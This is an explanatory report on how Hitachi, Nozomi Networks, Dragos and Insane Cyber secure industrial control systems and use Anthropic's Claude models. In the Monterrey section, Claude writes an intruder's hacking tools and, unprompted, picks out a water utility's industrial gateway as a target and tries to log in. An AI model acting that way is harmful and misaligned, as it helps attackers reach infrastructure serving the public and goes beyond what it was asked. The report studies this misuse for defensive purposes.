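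Neither company appears to have published how many working groups there are, who belongs to them or what they will produce. Hitachi could contribute knowledge that is hard to get from source code, such as which relays an engineer can restart while a line is live, or how a repaired gateway behaves when connected to a 20-year-old controller. Hitachi has not published any results from the program.

Anthropic is also only one of Hitachi's AI suppliers. On 10 June, Hitachi (2026) expanded an alliance with Google Cloud that includes cyber defence for customers. A week later, Hitachi (2026) announced plans to use OpenAI's security models and have the Cyber Center test them on systems Hitachi supplies. The Cyber Center could therefore compare Anthropic's and OpenAI's models on the same code, which would be useful to the other CIDP partners. Hitachi has not published such a comparison.

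### What Hitachi found with Mythos Preview

On 28 July, Hitachi (2026) reported that it had applied Mythos Preview to more than 100 use cases across the group as part of Glasswing and found potentially severe vulnerabilities that its existing tools had missed. Some were in software that Hitachi considers mission-critical, and others were in internet-facing interfaces.

The most striking result was in threat modelling, which means working out what an attacker might want from a system, where they could get in and what they could reach from there. This had taken security experts and developers several weeks for a program with millions of lines of code, but it took a few hours with Mythos Preview. Hitachi combined Mythos Preview with AI agents that could run repeated experiments and with a "harness", software around the model that set out how security experts approach the task.

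Mythos Preview also wrote code to demonstrate each suspected flaw and tested it during the scan. Hitachi reported that this made detection more accurate and greatly reduced the time developers spent checking false alarms. If others get the same result, it matters more than the faster threat modelling, because human checking was the main bottleneck in Glasswing's open-source work.

Hitachi did not publish the number of flaws, the share that turned out to be real or the number it had fixed. The figure of 100 refers to uses of the model, not flaws. Hitachi also did not name the products. It is unclear whether Mythos Preview has examined the firmware of any relay or interlocking. Demonstrating a flaw in such firmware would often require the physical device or a very good simulation. Hiroaki Koiwa, who heads the Cyber Center, said human expertise "remains essential for final assessments and risk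 decisions".

The time saving is also limited to one stage of the work. Suppose it takes 30 weeks to get from a first look at the code to a repaired relay in service, and threat modelling takes three of them. If Claude cuts those three weeks to an afternoon, about 27 weeks remain, including the wait for an outage when the repair can be installed.

### Both manufacturer and service provider

Hitachi's double role could cut some of those 27 weeks. Like Rockwell, it owns the source code of its products and can issue official patches. Through its service contracts, it may also know which customers run the affected version and already have engineers who visit them. A manufacturer without such contracts has to publish an advisory and rely on the right person at each customer to read it.

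Hitachi also sells managed security monitoring through its Hitachi Cyber business, using the platform of Nozomi Networks, another founding partner. In its announcement of the service, Hitachi identified Koiwa as chief executive of the subsidiary providing it. The same person therefore seems to have overseen both the search for flaws in Hitachi's products and the monitoring of customers' plants, at least for a time. That should make it easier to turn a newly found flaw into a warning or a detection rule before a patch is ready.

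The drawback is a conflict of interest. When Claude finds a flaw in an old relay, Hitachi can write a patch, which probably earns it little, or recommend a new relay or a larger service contract. The recommendation may well be right, since old equipment eventually becomes impossible to maintain, but the advice comes from the company that profits from it. There is no sign that Hitachi has abused this position. An operator could still reasonably ask one of the consultancies for a second opinion, although those firms also sell services.

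Hitachi's advantage is also limited to its own products. On 17 July, Hitachi (2026) announced work with NVIDIA on software that would let several AI agents connect and control the equipment at a customer's site, including equipment from other manufacturers. If a Siemens relay had a flaw, Hitachi would still have to wait for its competitor to patch it.

A service that can control equipment from many manufacturers is also an attractive target. The Next Web's *Hitachi partners with Anthropic to deploy Claude across 290,000 employees* warned that combining AI with operational technology gives attackers new openings. In 2015, the attackers in Ukraine had to break into three companies separately. If several utilities let one outside service operate their breakers, an attacker might need to break into only that service. Hitachi plans to limit the risk with OpenShell, the isolation software that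 Rockwell uses for its offline agent, and to test how the agents control equipment in a digital twin, a detailed simulation of a real site.

The digital twin might also help with patches. With a good simulation of a substation, Hitachi could test a patched relay against thousands of simulated faults before anyone installed it. Hitachi has not announced any such plan, and the simulation would be only as reliable as its model of the old equipment around the relay.

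## Nozomi Networks: seeing what is on an industrial network

Hitachi's managed monitoring service runs on a platform from Nozomi Networks, a San Francisco company that makes no controllers or relays. Nozomi sells sensors for industrial networks and software that uses their data to list devices and issue alerts. It launched its first product, Guardian, in 2013, according to Nozomi Networks (2023). Nozomi had 336 employees by December 2025, according to its new owner, Mitsubishi Electric. SecurityBrief Asia's *Mitsubishi Electric seals USD $1bn Nozomi Networks deal* (2026) reports annual revenue of just over $100 million and large customers in oil and gas, pharmaceuticals, utilities and mining.

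### From copied traffic to an alert

IT departments often find the devices on their networks by scanning, which means sending test messages to every address and recording the replies. This is risky in a plant, where an old controller may crash on a message it was not built to handle. NIST, the US standards agency, describes a simple scan for active addresses that made a nine-foot robotic arm swing through half a circle. Guardian therefore relies mainly on passive monitoring, which detects devices and threats from a copy of network traffic without sending anything to the equipment.

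The copy usually comes from a switch, the box that passes messages between devices. An engineer sets up a spare port on the switch as a "mirror port", which sends the sensor a duplicate of the messages passing through. The original messages still go to their destinations, so the plant keeps running if the sensor fails. Some older switches cannot copy messages this way, so the operator has to replace them or install taps, small devices that each copy the signal on one cable.

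Next, the sensor decodes the messages. If the plant uses Modbus, the operator's command raising the tank's switch-off level to 7.5 metres crosses the network as a 12-byte message. A general-purpose monitor might record only that the SCADA server sent something to the PLC. A Modbus decoder skips the first six bytes, which are bookkeeping, and reads the rest: one byte for the device's address, one for the action (6, meaning "write one register"), two for the register's number and two for the new value. If the plant stores levels in centimetres, the value is 750.

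Modbus is a published standard, but many manufacturers use undocumented protocols for sensitive jobs such as loading a program into a PLC. A monitoring company has to get the details from the manufacturer or work them out from recorded traffic.

The decoded messages also provide an inventory of devices. A network card's address normally begins with a code for its manufacturer. When an engineer's software connects to a PLC, it typically asks for the model and firmware version, and the sensor can read both from the reply. The inventory would show an operator which Logix controllers still need the September patch.

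During the first few weeks, the software also builds a baseline, a record of which devices normally exchange messages, what commands they send and how often. In the water plant, the baseline might show that the SCADA server reads the PLC's registers every two seconds and changes a setting about twice a week.

Suppose that at 2:40 on a Sunday morning, an attacker uses a contractor's laptop to load a new program into the PLC, identical to the old one except that it lacks the rule that stops the pump at 7 metres. The laptop reads the PLC's identity, takes it out of normal operation, transfers the program in pieces and restarts it. An engineer who had legitimately changed the program would send the same commands. The monitoring software raises an alert because the baseline contains no program download from that laptop, or from any computer at that hour. The alert includes the addresses of the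 laptop and the PLC, the time, the type of command and a packet capture (a recording of the traffic) that an analyst can examine.

The alert does not stop the download. Somebody has to phone the contractor, learn that nobody had scheduled any work, disconnect the laptop and restore the old program from a backup. If the water is at 5 metres and rising by half a metre an hour, they have six hours before the tank overflows. (Many PLCs also have a physical key that blocks program changes, which is a much cheaper defence, but engineers sometimes leave it in the position that allows them.)

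Monitoring a substation helps mainly if it reveals attackers before they send a command to open a breaker, because the line loses power almost as soon as they do. The attackers who cut power in Ukraine in 2015 had been in the power companies' networks for months.

The baseline is probably the weakest part of the method. If attackers are already on the network when the software builds the baseline, it treats their traffic as normal. Harmless but rare events, such as an annual overhaul, can set off dozens of alerts. A plant with 20 false alerts a day gets 7,300 a year, and an analyst who has closed thousands of them may well close a real alert too.

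### What the copy leaves out

Passive monitoring would give an uneven picture even of the small water plant:

| Equipment | What the copied traffic shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| PLC | Maker, model and firmware version, once other software has asked for them | Changes made through a cable plugged directly into the PLC |
| SCADA server | The commands it sends, and often its operating system | Which programs are running on it and who started them |
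| Flow meter read over Modbus | Its address and readings | Often its model and firmware version |
| Spare PLC, switched on but unused | An occasional broadcast message, or nothing | Almost everything else |
| Chlorine pump on a serial cable | Nothing, because the cable bypasses the switch | Everything except what the PLC passes on |

The sensor would also be unable to read most real commands if the utility replaced Modbus with an encrypted protocol. The utility would still be better off, because an attacker would find it much harder to send a false command, and preventing a false command is more valuable than detecting it.

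Nozomi's Smart Polling gathers information about devices that rarely send traffic, and fills in missing version numbers, by sending a few queries in each device's own protocol, much as an engineer's software would. Unlike passive monitoring, this adds traffic to the network, but it is far gentler than a scan. An operator can reasonably try it first on equipment that could stop without causing harm.

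A mirror port also does not carry traffic that two devices exchange directly by radio. Guardian Air, a separate sensor, picks up Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and other wireless signals. It could detect a Wi-Fi access point that a technician had hidden in a cabinet to avoid walking out to the pump, even if encryption kept it from reading the messages.

Nozomi also sells Arc, an endpoint agent (software installed on a machine to record its activity and, in some cases, block threats). The company launched Arc in 2023 for Windows, Mac and Linux machines in operational environments, and later added automated responses to threats. These responses are useful against fast-moving malicious software, but they must be used carefully. If Arc wrongly blocked part of the SCADA software, the pump would keep running but the operators could no longer monitor it.

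Arc Embedded is a sensor that runs inside the controller. The classic case for such a sensor is Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010 that damaged Iranian centrifuges while showing operators normal readings. A copy of the network traffic would have contained the same false readings. A sensor in the controller has a better chance of detecting a changed program, whether it arrived over the network or through a local cable. However, the manufacturer has to build in support for the sensor, so it does little for a controller from 2003. Mitsubishi Electric was the first manufacturer to do so, in 2024, before it bought Nozomi.

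Serial cables are still awkward to monitor. The operator can fit a special tap to each one or rely on what the PLC reports about the equipment at the other end.

### What Nozomi has said about Claude

Nozomi Networks joined the CIDP with more than a decade of experience in securing OT and critical infrastructure, which it would use to help operators adopt AI "safely and effectively". This work focuses on how operators use AI, whereas Project Glasswing was mostly about finding flaws.

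When Nozomi Networks joined Glasswing, it promised to use advanced models to find OT vulnerabilities "in our own platform", to contribute to Anthropic's research and to share findings with other defenders. The first promise probably means searching Nozomi's own software for flaws. This is worth doing because Guardian has to decode messages from any device on the network, including one an attacker controls, and programming mistakes are common in decoders. An attacker who took over the sensor or its management software could also get a map of the plant, with the firmware version of many of its devices.

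Claude could plausibly help with Nozomi's ordinary work too, for example by drafting a decoder for an undocumented protocol or explaining an alert to an operator who is not a security specialist. Insane Cyber, another founding partner, has tested Claude on recorded industrial traffic. Nozomi does not appear to have published any results from using Claude in Glasswing or the CIDP.

In a survey published by Nozomi Networks and the analyst firm Takepoint Research, only 11.9% of respondents had formally mapped and reviewed which AI decisions could directly affect physical processes, safety systems or continued operation. This suggests why safe use needs attention. Nozomi has an interest in such a result because it sells products to operators who worry about these risks. The low figure is still believable, since few plants have a complete list of their devices, let alone of the decisions that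 software makes about them.

Jonathon Gordon of Takepoint expected organisations to be most successful if they expand their use of AI without giving it more authority than their controls and evidence can support. In the water plant, an operator might let Claude read alerts and suggest a firewall rule, but require an engineer to approve the rule and give Claude no way to write to the PLC. This fits the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which several agencies wrote together and which call for oversight, continuous testing of models and plans for incidents that involve AI.

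Denying Claude any route to the controller is safer than asking a person to approve each change, because it does not depend on anyone's attention. An engineer who has accepted 200 good suggestions may not look closely at the next one.

### The AI in Nozomi's products

Nozomi was selling AI long before it worked with Anthropic. Its eBook for prospective customers, *Winning the AI-Powered Cyberwar*, describes more than a decade of refining the company's AI engine and says that the platform uses "a range of AI methodologies". Much of this is presumably statistics and machine learning applied to traffic, as in the baseline, and very different from a language model like Claude. A program that checks whether a write command is unusual doesn't need to generate text, and it can run quickly on a modest computer at the plant.

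Vantage IQ, an addition to Nozomi's cloud platform, is closer to what most people now mean by AI. It connects related alerts and lets users ask about their networks in ordinary language. *Nozomi Unveils Private AI to Defend Critical Infrastructure* (Rivera, 2026) described Vantage IQ's language model as private, "company-trained" and designed for both security analysts and executives.

Rivera also wrote that the model uses internal data exclusively. This probably means that Nozomi adapted an existing model, or that the model answers only from data inside Nozomi's system. Nozomi is unlikely to have built a language model from its own records alone, because a model needs an enormous amount of general text to become fluent. It is unclear how often the model's answers are right or which model Nozomi started from, though there is no sign that it was Claude.

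The word "private" may reassure operators who do not want to send plant data to an AI company, but they would still be trusting Nozomi's cloud with that data. For operators who won't accept that either, Nozomi sells a management console that runs on their own premises.

Nozomi also advertises that Gartner, a market research firm, named it the company to beat for AI in its field. This judgement concerns Nozomi's market position and gives little idea of how many attacks its software would catch. More useful figures would be the share of simulated attacks the software detected at a real plant and the number of false alerts per day.

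### A monitor owned by an equipment maker

Mitsubishi Electric announced on 9 September 2025 that it would buy the shares in Nozomi it did not already own, and completed the purchase in late January 2026. SecurityBrief Asia reported the value as $1 billion, nearly ten times Nozomi's annual revenue. Nozomi is now a wholly owned subsidiary of Mitsubishi Electric, which makes PLCs, power equipment and railway systems and so competes with both Rockwell and Hitachi.

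The most obvious worry is that Mitsubishi's salespeople could use Nozomi's inventory of an operator's equipment. The inventory may show, for example, that a plant has 60 ageing Rockwell controllers, some with flaws that Rockwell will not patch. Rival manufacturers may also become less willing to explain their protocols to a Mitsubishi subsidiary. Nozomi's decoders could then slowly get worse on all equipment except Mitsubishi's, without anyone intending it.

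Nozomi's researchers also look for flaws in industrial products, and in 2022 they disclosed several in Mitsubishi's programming software. Customers can judge Nozomi's independence partly by whether it continues to disclose flaws in Mitsubishi's products as promptly as those in other manufacturers' products.

When Mitsubishi Electric's purchase closed, Nozomi Networks said it would keep its independent operations, its existing sales partnerships and a "vendor-neutral technology roadmap". Process Online's *Mitsubishi Electric completes acquisition of Nozomi Networks* (2026) reported a similar assurance that it would support equipment from many suppliers. Nozomi Networks has also expanded a partnership with Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories, a large American maker of protective relays. The expanded partnership is better evidence that little will change than the company's own promise, because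 Schweitzer was free to decline.

There is also a financial reason to believe Nozomi: a monitor that worked well only with Mitsubishi's equipment would lose many of the customers that made Nozomi worth $1 billion. But in Design Solutions' *Mitsubishi Electric acquires Nozomi*, Satoshi Takeda, Mitsubishi's chief information officer, said he wanted the two companies to create new services together. Those services could be useful to customers and still require Nozomi to share more with its parent.

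This matters in the CIDP because Nozomi now works alongside two of its parent's competitors. If Nozomi used Claude to find a flaw in a Logix controller at a customer's plant, Rockwell would need the details quickly, and Mitsubishi's controller business should not get them before a patch was ready. A written rule about who at Mitsubishi may see such findings, with an outside audit, would reassure Rockwell more than a general promise of independence. Neither Nozomi nor Mitsubishi appears to have published such a rule.

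## Dragos: tracking attackers and deciding which flaws matter

Dragos is best known for studying attackers. It also sells monitoring software that works much like Nozomi's, and the two companies compete for many of the same customers. Robert M. Lee, a former US Air Force cyber officer, co-founded Dragos in 2016 and still runs it. In August, Dragos (2026) said its customers included nine of the ten largest US electric utilities.

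Dragos also gets much of its knowledge from those customers. It collects data from sensors in their plants and from the break-ins its staff investigate, and adds its own research into attackers' tools. After finding a new kind of intrusion at one utility, Dragos can write a detection rule and send it to the others. From a rule based on an earlier case, an analyst can also learn who has behaved this way before and what they did next, whereas a baseline would show only that the intruder's commands were unusual.

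### The groups Dragos tracks

Dragos defines a threat group as a set of intrusions with enough in common, such as methods, servers or choice of victims, to suggest that the same people are responsible. It tracks more than 26 groups that target OT and generally avoids naming the governments behind them, though other companies do name them. A utility can defend itself against a group's methods, such as password theft, without knowing which government is involved. Dragos attributes the Ukrainian blackouts of 2015 and 2016 to two groups, KAMACITE and ELECTRUM, which both overlap with what others call Sandworm.

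Dragos divides an industrial attack into two stages. In the first, attackers get into a network and look around. In the second, they use what they learned to prepare and carry out an attack on the physical process. In its yearly report, released in February 2026, Dragos warned that attackers were moving towards the second stage by mapping control loops. A control loop is a cycle of measurement and adjustment, like the one that keeps the water tank between 3 and 7 metres. Attackers who know only that the plant has a PLC may be able to crash it, but those who have mapped the loop also know which register to set to 9 metres.

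Dragos described the following activity in 2025. The last column suggests what a utility might do with the information.

| Group | What Dragos observed | What a utility could check |
|---|---|---|
| KAMACITE | Surveyed operator screens, motor drives, meters and remote gateways in the US between March and July | Whether anyone can reach such devices from the internet |
| ELECTRUM | Attacked Polish energy infrastructure in December, including wind and solar sites | Whether small unstaffed sites have the same protection as large ones |
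| SYLVANITE | Broke in through flaws in devices at the edge of the network, then handed access to VOLTZITE | Whether remote-access equipment has the latest patches |
| VOLTZITE | Copied configuration files and alarm data to learn what makes a process stop | Who has logged in to the engineers' computers |
| PYROXENE | Posed as recruiters on LinkedIn to approach operations staff | Whether those staff know about the trick |

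A utility with one security engineer can't check everything, but it can probably check these five things in a week.

State-backed groups are a small part of the problem. Dragos counted 119 ransomware groups (criminals who lock a victim's computers and demand payment) attacking industrial organisations in 2025, up from 80 the year before. They hit about 3,300 organisations. Dragos thinks the true number of victims is far higher, because companies often record an incident as an IT problem when the locked machine was a Windows server running SCADA software.

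The most important finding for the CIDP is probably that in 73% of all the break-ins Dragos has investigated, the attackers used compromised credentials for a VPN or a jump host, the usual ways into a plant network from outside. Finding flaws in the plant's software would have done little to stop them, as in Ukraine in 2015.

Dragos's figures come mostly from organisations that hired it, which makes them hard to generalise. It found adequate network monitoring in 46% of its assessments, while SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report* put the share of OT networks worldwide with any monitoring below 10%. Companies that pay for an assessment are presumably more careful than most. Dragos also sells monitoring, so it has a reason to emphasise how few networks have it, but both figures suggest the shortage is real.

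### Now, next or never

Dragos also uses its knowledge of attackers to rank vulnerabilities. In a brochure, Dragos describes setting priorities by "real adversary activity and operational impact" instead of raw CVSS scores. An operator therefore needs to know whether attackers use a flaw or could easily do so, and what would happen to the plant if they did. Each flaw falls into one of three classes based on the answers. The shares below are Dragos's figures for 2025 (they add up to 101% because of rounding), and the examples apply the classes to the town's water plant.

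| Class | Share | What the operator should do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 3% | Act immediately | Attackers are already using a flaw in the remote-access gateway, and they need no password |
| Next | 71% | Apply a compensating control, or patch at the next maintenance | Someone already on the plant network could crash the PLC |
| Never | 27% | Nothing | Someone already on the plant network could change a setting in a PLC that accepts Modbus commands from anyone |

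The attacker made the tank overflow by changing a setting, but patching the flaw in the last example would not prevent that, because Modbus already lets anyone on the network change settings. The attacker would send an ordinary write command instead, and the utility would have stopped its pump for nothing.

"Never" is too strong for some of these flaws. If the utility later replaced Modbus with a protocol that checks who sent each command, the same flaw would let an attacker bypass that check, and someone would have to remember the flaw was there.

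In its press release, Dragos gave a slightly different "now" share of 2%, counting only flaws relevant to industrial control systems. Dragos also reported active exploitation for 4% of the advisories or flaws it reviewed, which is more than the share needing immediate action. The two percentages may be shares of different totals, or Dragos may think that some exploited flaws can wait if the operator has other protection.

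Sorting flaws by urgency matters more as the list gets longer. Suppose a utility can install 40 patches a year and has 1,000 known flaws in its equipment, of which 30 are urgent. If it patches them in the order they arrived, it will fix about one urgent flaw a year (40 × 0.03 = 1.2). If it sorts them first, it can fix all 30 and install ten other patches. If AI raises the total to 10,000 and the urgent share stays the same, the utility will have 300 urgent flaws and still only 40 patches a year. Even with perfect sorting, it would have to rely on compensating controls for most of them.

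Severity scores are a poor substitute for this work. Dragos found incorrect CVSS scores for a quarter of the industrial flaws it checked in two US government sources. About a quarter of advisories offered neither a patch nor any other way to reduce the risk, and Dragos had to supply alternative measures for 52%. Dragos staff have to do all this work, so a large number of findings from Claude could overwhelm the people who rank flaws, as it did open-source maintainers.

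Claude might help with the ranking too. Johnson reported that Anthropic's long-term goal in its open-source work is to automate most triage (deciding which findings need attention first) and patching. Industrial triage is harder to automate because much of the information it requires is not in the code. Claude could find a serious flaw by reading the gateway's firmware, but it would need other sources to learn that the gateway can be reached from the internet, or that the pump behind it supplies a hospital.

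AI-discovered flaws are also harder to sort into the three classes. If Claude finds a flaw that nobody knew about, there is no record of attackers using it, so Dragos has to rank it by how easily attackers could reach it and how much harm they could do. That rank may change quickly. Dragos reported that a group it calls AZURITE uses published demonstration code against victims before they have installed the patch. With AI, more attackers could write such code themselves from an advisory, so a flaw that could safely wait until the spring shutdown might become urgent before then.

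Dragos also complains that, in several investigations, it told a manufacturer that attackers were using a flaw and then waited more than 90 days for public disclosure while attacks continued elsewhere. The CIDP could plausibly shorten that wait when the manufacturer is Rockwell or Hitachi.

### The water utility in Monterrey

Dragos has also investigated an intrusion in which the attacker used Claude. In late February 2026, the security company Gambit recovered a large collection of files from a hacking campaign against Mexican government bodies. One victim was the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey metropolitan area. Gambit brought in Dragos to assess the threat to the utility's control systems, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*, and Dragos published its report on 6 May.

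The campaign ran from December 2025 to February 2026. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* reports 11 government organisations plus the utility as victims, while Cybersecurity Help's *Hackers target Mexican water utility in AI-driven campaign* reports nine government agencies. Nobody has publicly identified the intruder, and Dragos found no overlap with any group it tracks.

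Dragos' *AI in the Breach* is the fullest public account of the water case. Dragos examined more than 350 files, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. The intruder used Claude to plan the work and to write and revise the tools, and used OpenAI's GPT models to analyse stolen data and produce structured output in Spanish. The largest tool was a 17,000-line program written entirely by Claude. Its methods were already public, but when something failed, Claude could adapt them within hours, while a person might have needed days or weeks.

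In January, after getting into the utility's office network, the intruder told Claude to survey it. Claude found a server running an industrial gateway, which passes data between the plant's equipment and the office systems. Although the intruder had not asked about industrial equipment, Claude recognised the gateway's purpose, rated it a valuable target and tried to log in. Every attempt failed, and Dragos found no further evidence that the intruder had breached the control systems.

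Claude chose this target without being told to, while carrying out the intruder's request for a broad survey of a hacked network. Picking out the most valuable machines is a natural part of such a survey.

In promoting the report, Dragos also called the incident the first documented AI-assisted attack "on an OT environment". That description is generous, since the intruder had found a server from the office network and failed to log in to it. Dragos was more careful in the analysis itself, writing that investigators had not seen AI carry out infrastructure attacks autonomously and that the models of the time gave attackers no new industrial capabilities.

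In February, when Gambit's findings first became public, Anthropic told Bloomberg News that it had investigated, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts involved. It also said that one of its newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, had probes that could disrupt misuse. This response concerned the campaign as a whole and came more than two months before Dragos published its analysis of the water utility. The intruder had already stolen a great deal of government and civilian data by the time of the ban.

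### What the case shows about expertise

An attacker on an office network used to need some industrial knowledge to recognise which server led towards the pumps. In Monterrey, Claude supplied that knowledge within hours. Dragos saw no sign that the intruder had any meaningful knowledge of OT, and noted that far more criminals know how to break into office networks than into plant networks. If a model can help them find a plant's systems, more of them might try to break in. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026) passed the findings on to water utilities the day after Dragos published them.

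This is good evidence that AI lowers the expertise needed for one step, finding the target, but weaker evidence of how much. A competent hacker who had never seen a water plant might have searched for the gateway's name online and reached the same conclusion in ten minutes. Dragos also inferred what the intruder knew from the files left behind, and the intruder may have known more than those files show.

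To overflow a tank, the intruder would still have had to get past the login, reach the PLC, work out which register held the switch-off level and change it without anyone noticing in time. The case provides almost no evidence of how many of these steps Claude could have managed. One failure is not enough to estimate a success rate, and this one came to light only because Gambit recovered the files. More careful intruders may have done better without anyone finding out.

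Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* describes some laboratory evidence on the later steps. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, used Claude to emulate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant in far less time than a human expert would have needed. The researchers were specialists working on a simulation they understood, so the result shows that Claude can speed up experts, not that a beginner could do the same in Monterrey. The intruder used models from before April 2026, when Anthropic began giving selected defenders Mythos Preview, so the failed logins do not show what an attacker could do with a model of that strength.

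Dragos concluded that strategies based only on prevention will become less effective and that operators also need monitoring inside the plant network. This is probably right, although Dragos sells such monitoring, and in this case prevention worked because a login page stopped the intruder. The simplest step for another utility is to check the password on its own gateway.

### Dragos as a customer and partner of Anthropic

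Dragos was using Anthropic's products before either of Anthropic's security programs existed. Nextgov reported that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk early in 2026, after the company refused to ease restrictions on using its technology for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Dragos has contracts with US government agencies, so it had something to lose by continuing to use Anthropic's products. Bloomberg's *Dragos CEO Says He Won’t Drop Anthropic Without a Formal Order* (2026) reported on 23 March that Lee would stop using them only if the government formally told Dragos to.

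That history makes the Monterrey report more credible, because Dragos published an unflattering account of a supplier's product. Dragos joined Project Glasswing the following month. It said it would use Claude Mythos Preview in the project to look for unknown flaws in its own products, and share what it learned about how well such models handle OT software. Other partners could use those findings. Dragos described the model as a new tool for its established research, not a substitute for it.

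Dragos does not appear to have published any results from this work or described what it will do in the CIDP. Its knowledge of attackers would be an obvious contribution, since Anthropic promised to share its own threat research with partners. Anthropic can see how people misuse Claude, while Dragos can see what happens inside plants, and in Monterrey a third company had to find the files that connected the two.

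### EmberAI

On 23 June 2026 Dragos launched EmberAI, an assistant that lets analysts ask in ordinary language about their equipment, its vulnerabilities and network activity. According to SC Media's *Dragos launches AI assistant for industrial control system cybersecurity* (2026), EmberAI draws on more than a decade of Dragos data and connects alerts to the groups Dragos tracks. After an alert about an unexpected program download at 2:40 a.m., an analyst could ask whether any known group works this way and which other controllers have the same weakness. The analyst still makes the final decision.

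EmberAI has no stated link to Claude or the CIDP, and Dragos does not appear to have said which language model it uses. Dragos promotes EmberAI with arguments against relying on general-purpose models like Claude. SecurityInfoWatch's *Dragos Launches EmberAI to Bring OT-Native AI to Industrial Cybersecurity* reported Dragos's view that general-purpose AI tools often lack the context to tell a critical exposure from routine activity. Dragos also promises that customers' data stays in their own environment. Help Net Security's *Dragos unveils OT-native AI to help critical infrastructure teams prioritize threats faster* reported that Dragos cited Gartner's advice against feeding sensitive plant data into an "opaque, cloud-based global model".

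Claude is a general-purpose model that runs in the cloud, so Dragos will have to explain to customers why it suits some jobs and not others. Dragos can use Claude on its own source code, as Rockwell does, without contradicting its objection to using such models on customers' systems. CIDP partners that want Claude to examine those systems will face the same objection, although a general model with the right data may overcome the lack of context.

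### Acquisitions and a new majority owner

Dragos spent much of 2026 expanding beyond traditional industrial equipment. On 1 June, Dragos (2026) announced that it had bought Phosphorus, which secures connected devices. On 21 September, Dragos (2026) announced the purchase of two more companies, runZero and NetRise.

runZero finds and identifies devices across office, plant and cloud networks without needing software or passwords on them. NetRise analyses firmware to find out what software is inside it. That second ability could become very useful as AI finds more flaws in open-source code. Suppose Claude discovers a flaw in a free library that handles network messages. A manufacturer may have copied the library into a controller in 2012 and never mentioned it in the manual. The utility's inventory shows the controller's model and firmware version, but only an analysis of the firmware would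 show that the flaw is in there too. todb (2026), in *By our powers combined!*, welcomed the merger on runZero's behalf and described a combined view of IT, OT and firmware.

The purchases were part of a larger deal in which the consultancy Accenture, another founding partner, agreed in June to buy a majority of Dragos together with both smaller companies. Alspach (2026), in *Accenture Aims For OT Security Push With Dragos Deal*, put the value of the combined business at $4.175 billion. Accenture's investment had closed by the time Dragos announced the purchases. Hale (2026), in *Dragos Deals for NetRise, runZero*, reported that Dragos would keep its leadership and stay neutral between vendors.

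Accenture owns Dragos and, unlike Nozomi's owner Mitsubishi, does not make controllers, so Rockwell has less reason to worry about sharing the details of a flaw with Dragos. But Deloitte, PwC and Booz Allen compete with Accenture for consulting work, and may now hesitate to recommend Dragos's software or let Dragos see their clients' networks. None of the deals has a stated connection to Claude or the CIDP, and Accenture and Dragos agreed to theirs almost four months before the program began.

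### A chief AI officer

On 4 November, Dragos (2026) announced that Rob T. Lee had become its first chief AI officer, reporting to Robert M. Lee. Rob T. Lee came from the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists. He had taught and developed courses there for more than 25 years and most recently led its work on AI. At Dragos he will advise customers on using AI safely, lead research on AI in OT and help the company expand its own use of AI.

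Rob T. Lee argued that industrial operators have to decide early what a model may access or control and when a person must be involved, because a water plant often cannot undo an AI agent's mistake the way an office usually can. The CIDP will also have to answer these questions before anyone uses Claude near operating equipment. Lee's job includes bringing industrial expertise to "AI industry partners", which could well mean Anthropic, but Dragos did not name the partners or mention the program.

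## Insane Cyber: tests of Claude on industrial data

Dan Gunter founded Insane Cyber in San Antonio, Texas, in 2020, after running research and development at Dragos. He also served in the US Air Force, according to a speaker biography, Fortinet's *Dan Gunter*. The company is the smallest of the three industrial security specialists in the CIDP. Insane Cyber (2024) announced in May 2024 that it had raised $4.2 million, partly from a large energy company it did not name. It has since received money from In-Q-Tel, a non-profit fund that invests on behalf of US national security agencies.

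Despite its size, Insane Cyber has published more about using AI on data from working plants than Rockwell, Hitachi, Nozomi or Dragos.

### Valkyrie and Cygnet

Insane Cyber's main product, Valkyrie, examines network traffic much as Nozomi's monitoring software does, but also collects records from the plant's Windows computers. After the 2:40 a.m. program download at the water plant, the contractor's laptop might have logs that show which account the intruder used and whether anyone had plugged in a USB stick. An investigator may need both the logs and the traffic to tell a contractor's mistake from a stolen password.

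Many industrial sites have no permanent sensors. Insane Cyber sells a portable kit for them, Cygnet, which runs Valkyrie without an internet connection. A post in the company's *Industry Insight* gives the example of a gas compressor station "three hours past the last gas station". Some of the company's customers have thousands of scattered devices and a security team of two or three people. The company's announcement *Federal and Commercial Users Flock to Valkyrie Powered Cygnet Flyaway Kits* (2025) described wide use by utilities and government agencies but gave no numbers.

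A team that connects Cygnet to a site for one week a year records about 2% of the year's traffic, and an intruder may do nothing that week. Windows logs partly make up for this, since they can go back months before the visit.

The company also investigates break-ins. Its responders isolate the affected machines, work out how the attacker got in and what they reached, and help the operator restart safely. Insane Cyber's *OT Incident Response for Critical Infrastructure* lists some of the obstacles: many plant networks have few internal barriers, industrial devices keep few logs, and operators may forbid endpoint agents. Responders therefore depend heavily on recorded traffic, which can take an expert weeks to analyse. Insane Cyber has tried to speed up this analysis with AI.

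### Ten minutes instead of 120 hours

Insane Cyber's *From 120 Hours to 10 Minutes*, published on 24 June 2026, describes how a frontier model worked through a real investigation with data from an industrial site. The model produced a first pass in about ten minutes. Rob Bair, Anthropic's head of national security, asked Gunter how long his best analyst would have needed. Gunter, whose best analysts come from US national laboratories, answered about 120 hours. The company did not name the model, but it was probably Claude, which Valkyrie uses.

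Since 120 hours is 7,200 minutes, the model produced its first pass 720 times as fast. The saving on the whole job is much smaller:

| What the comparison counts | Without the model | With the model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass only | 120 hours | 10 minutes | 720 |
| First pass plus one hour of expert checking | 120 hours | 1 hour 10 minutes | about 103 |
| The same, for a job that would take an analyst 40 hours | 40 hours | 1 hour 10 minutes | about 34 |
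| First pass, checking and 80 hours of other work | 200 hours | 81 hours 10 minutes | about 2.5 |

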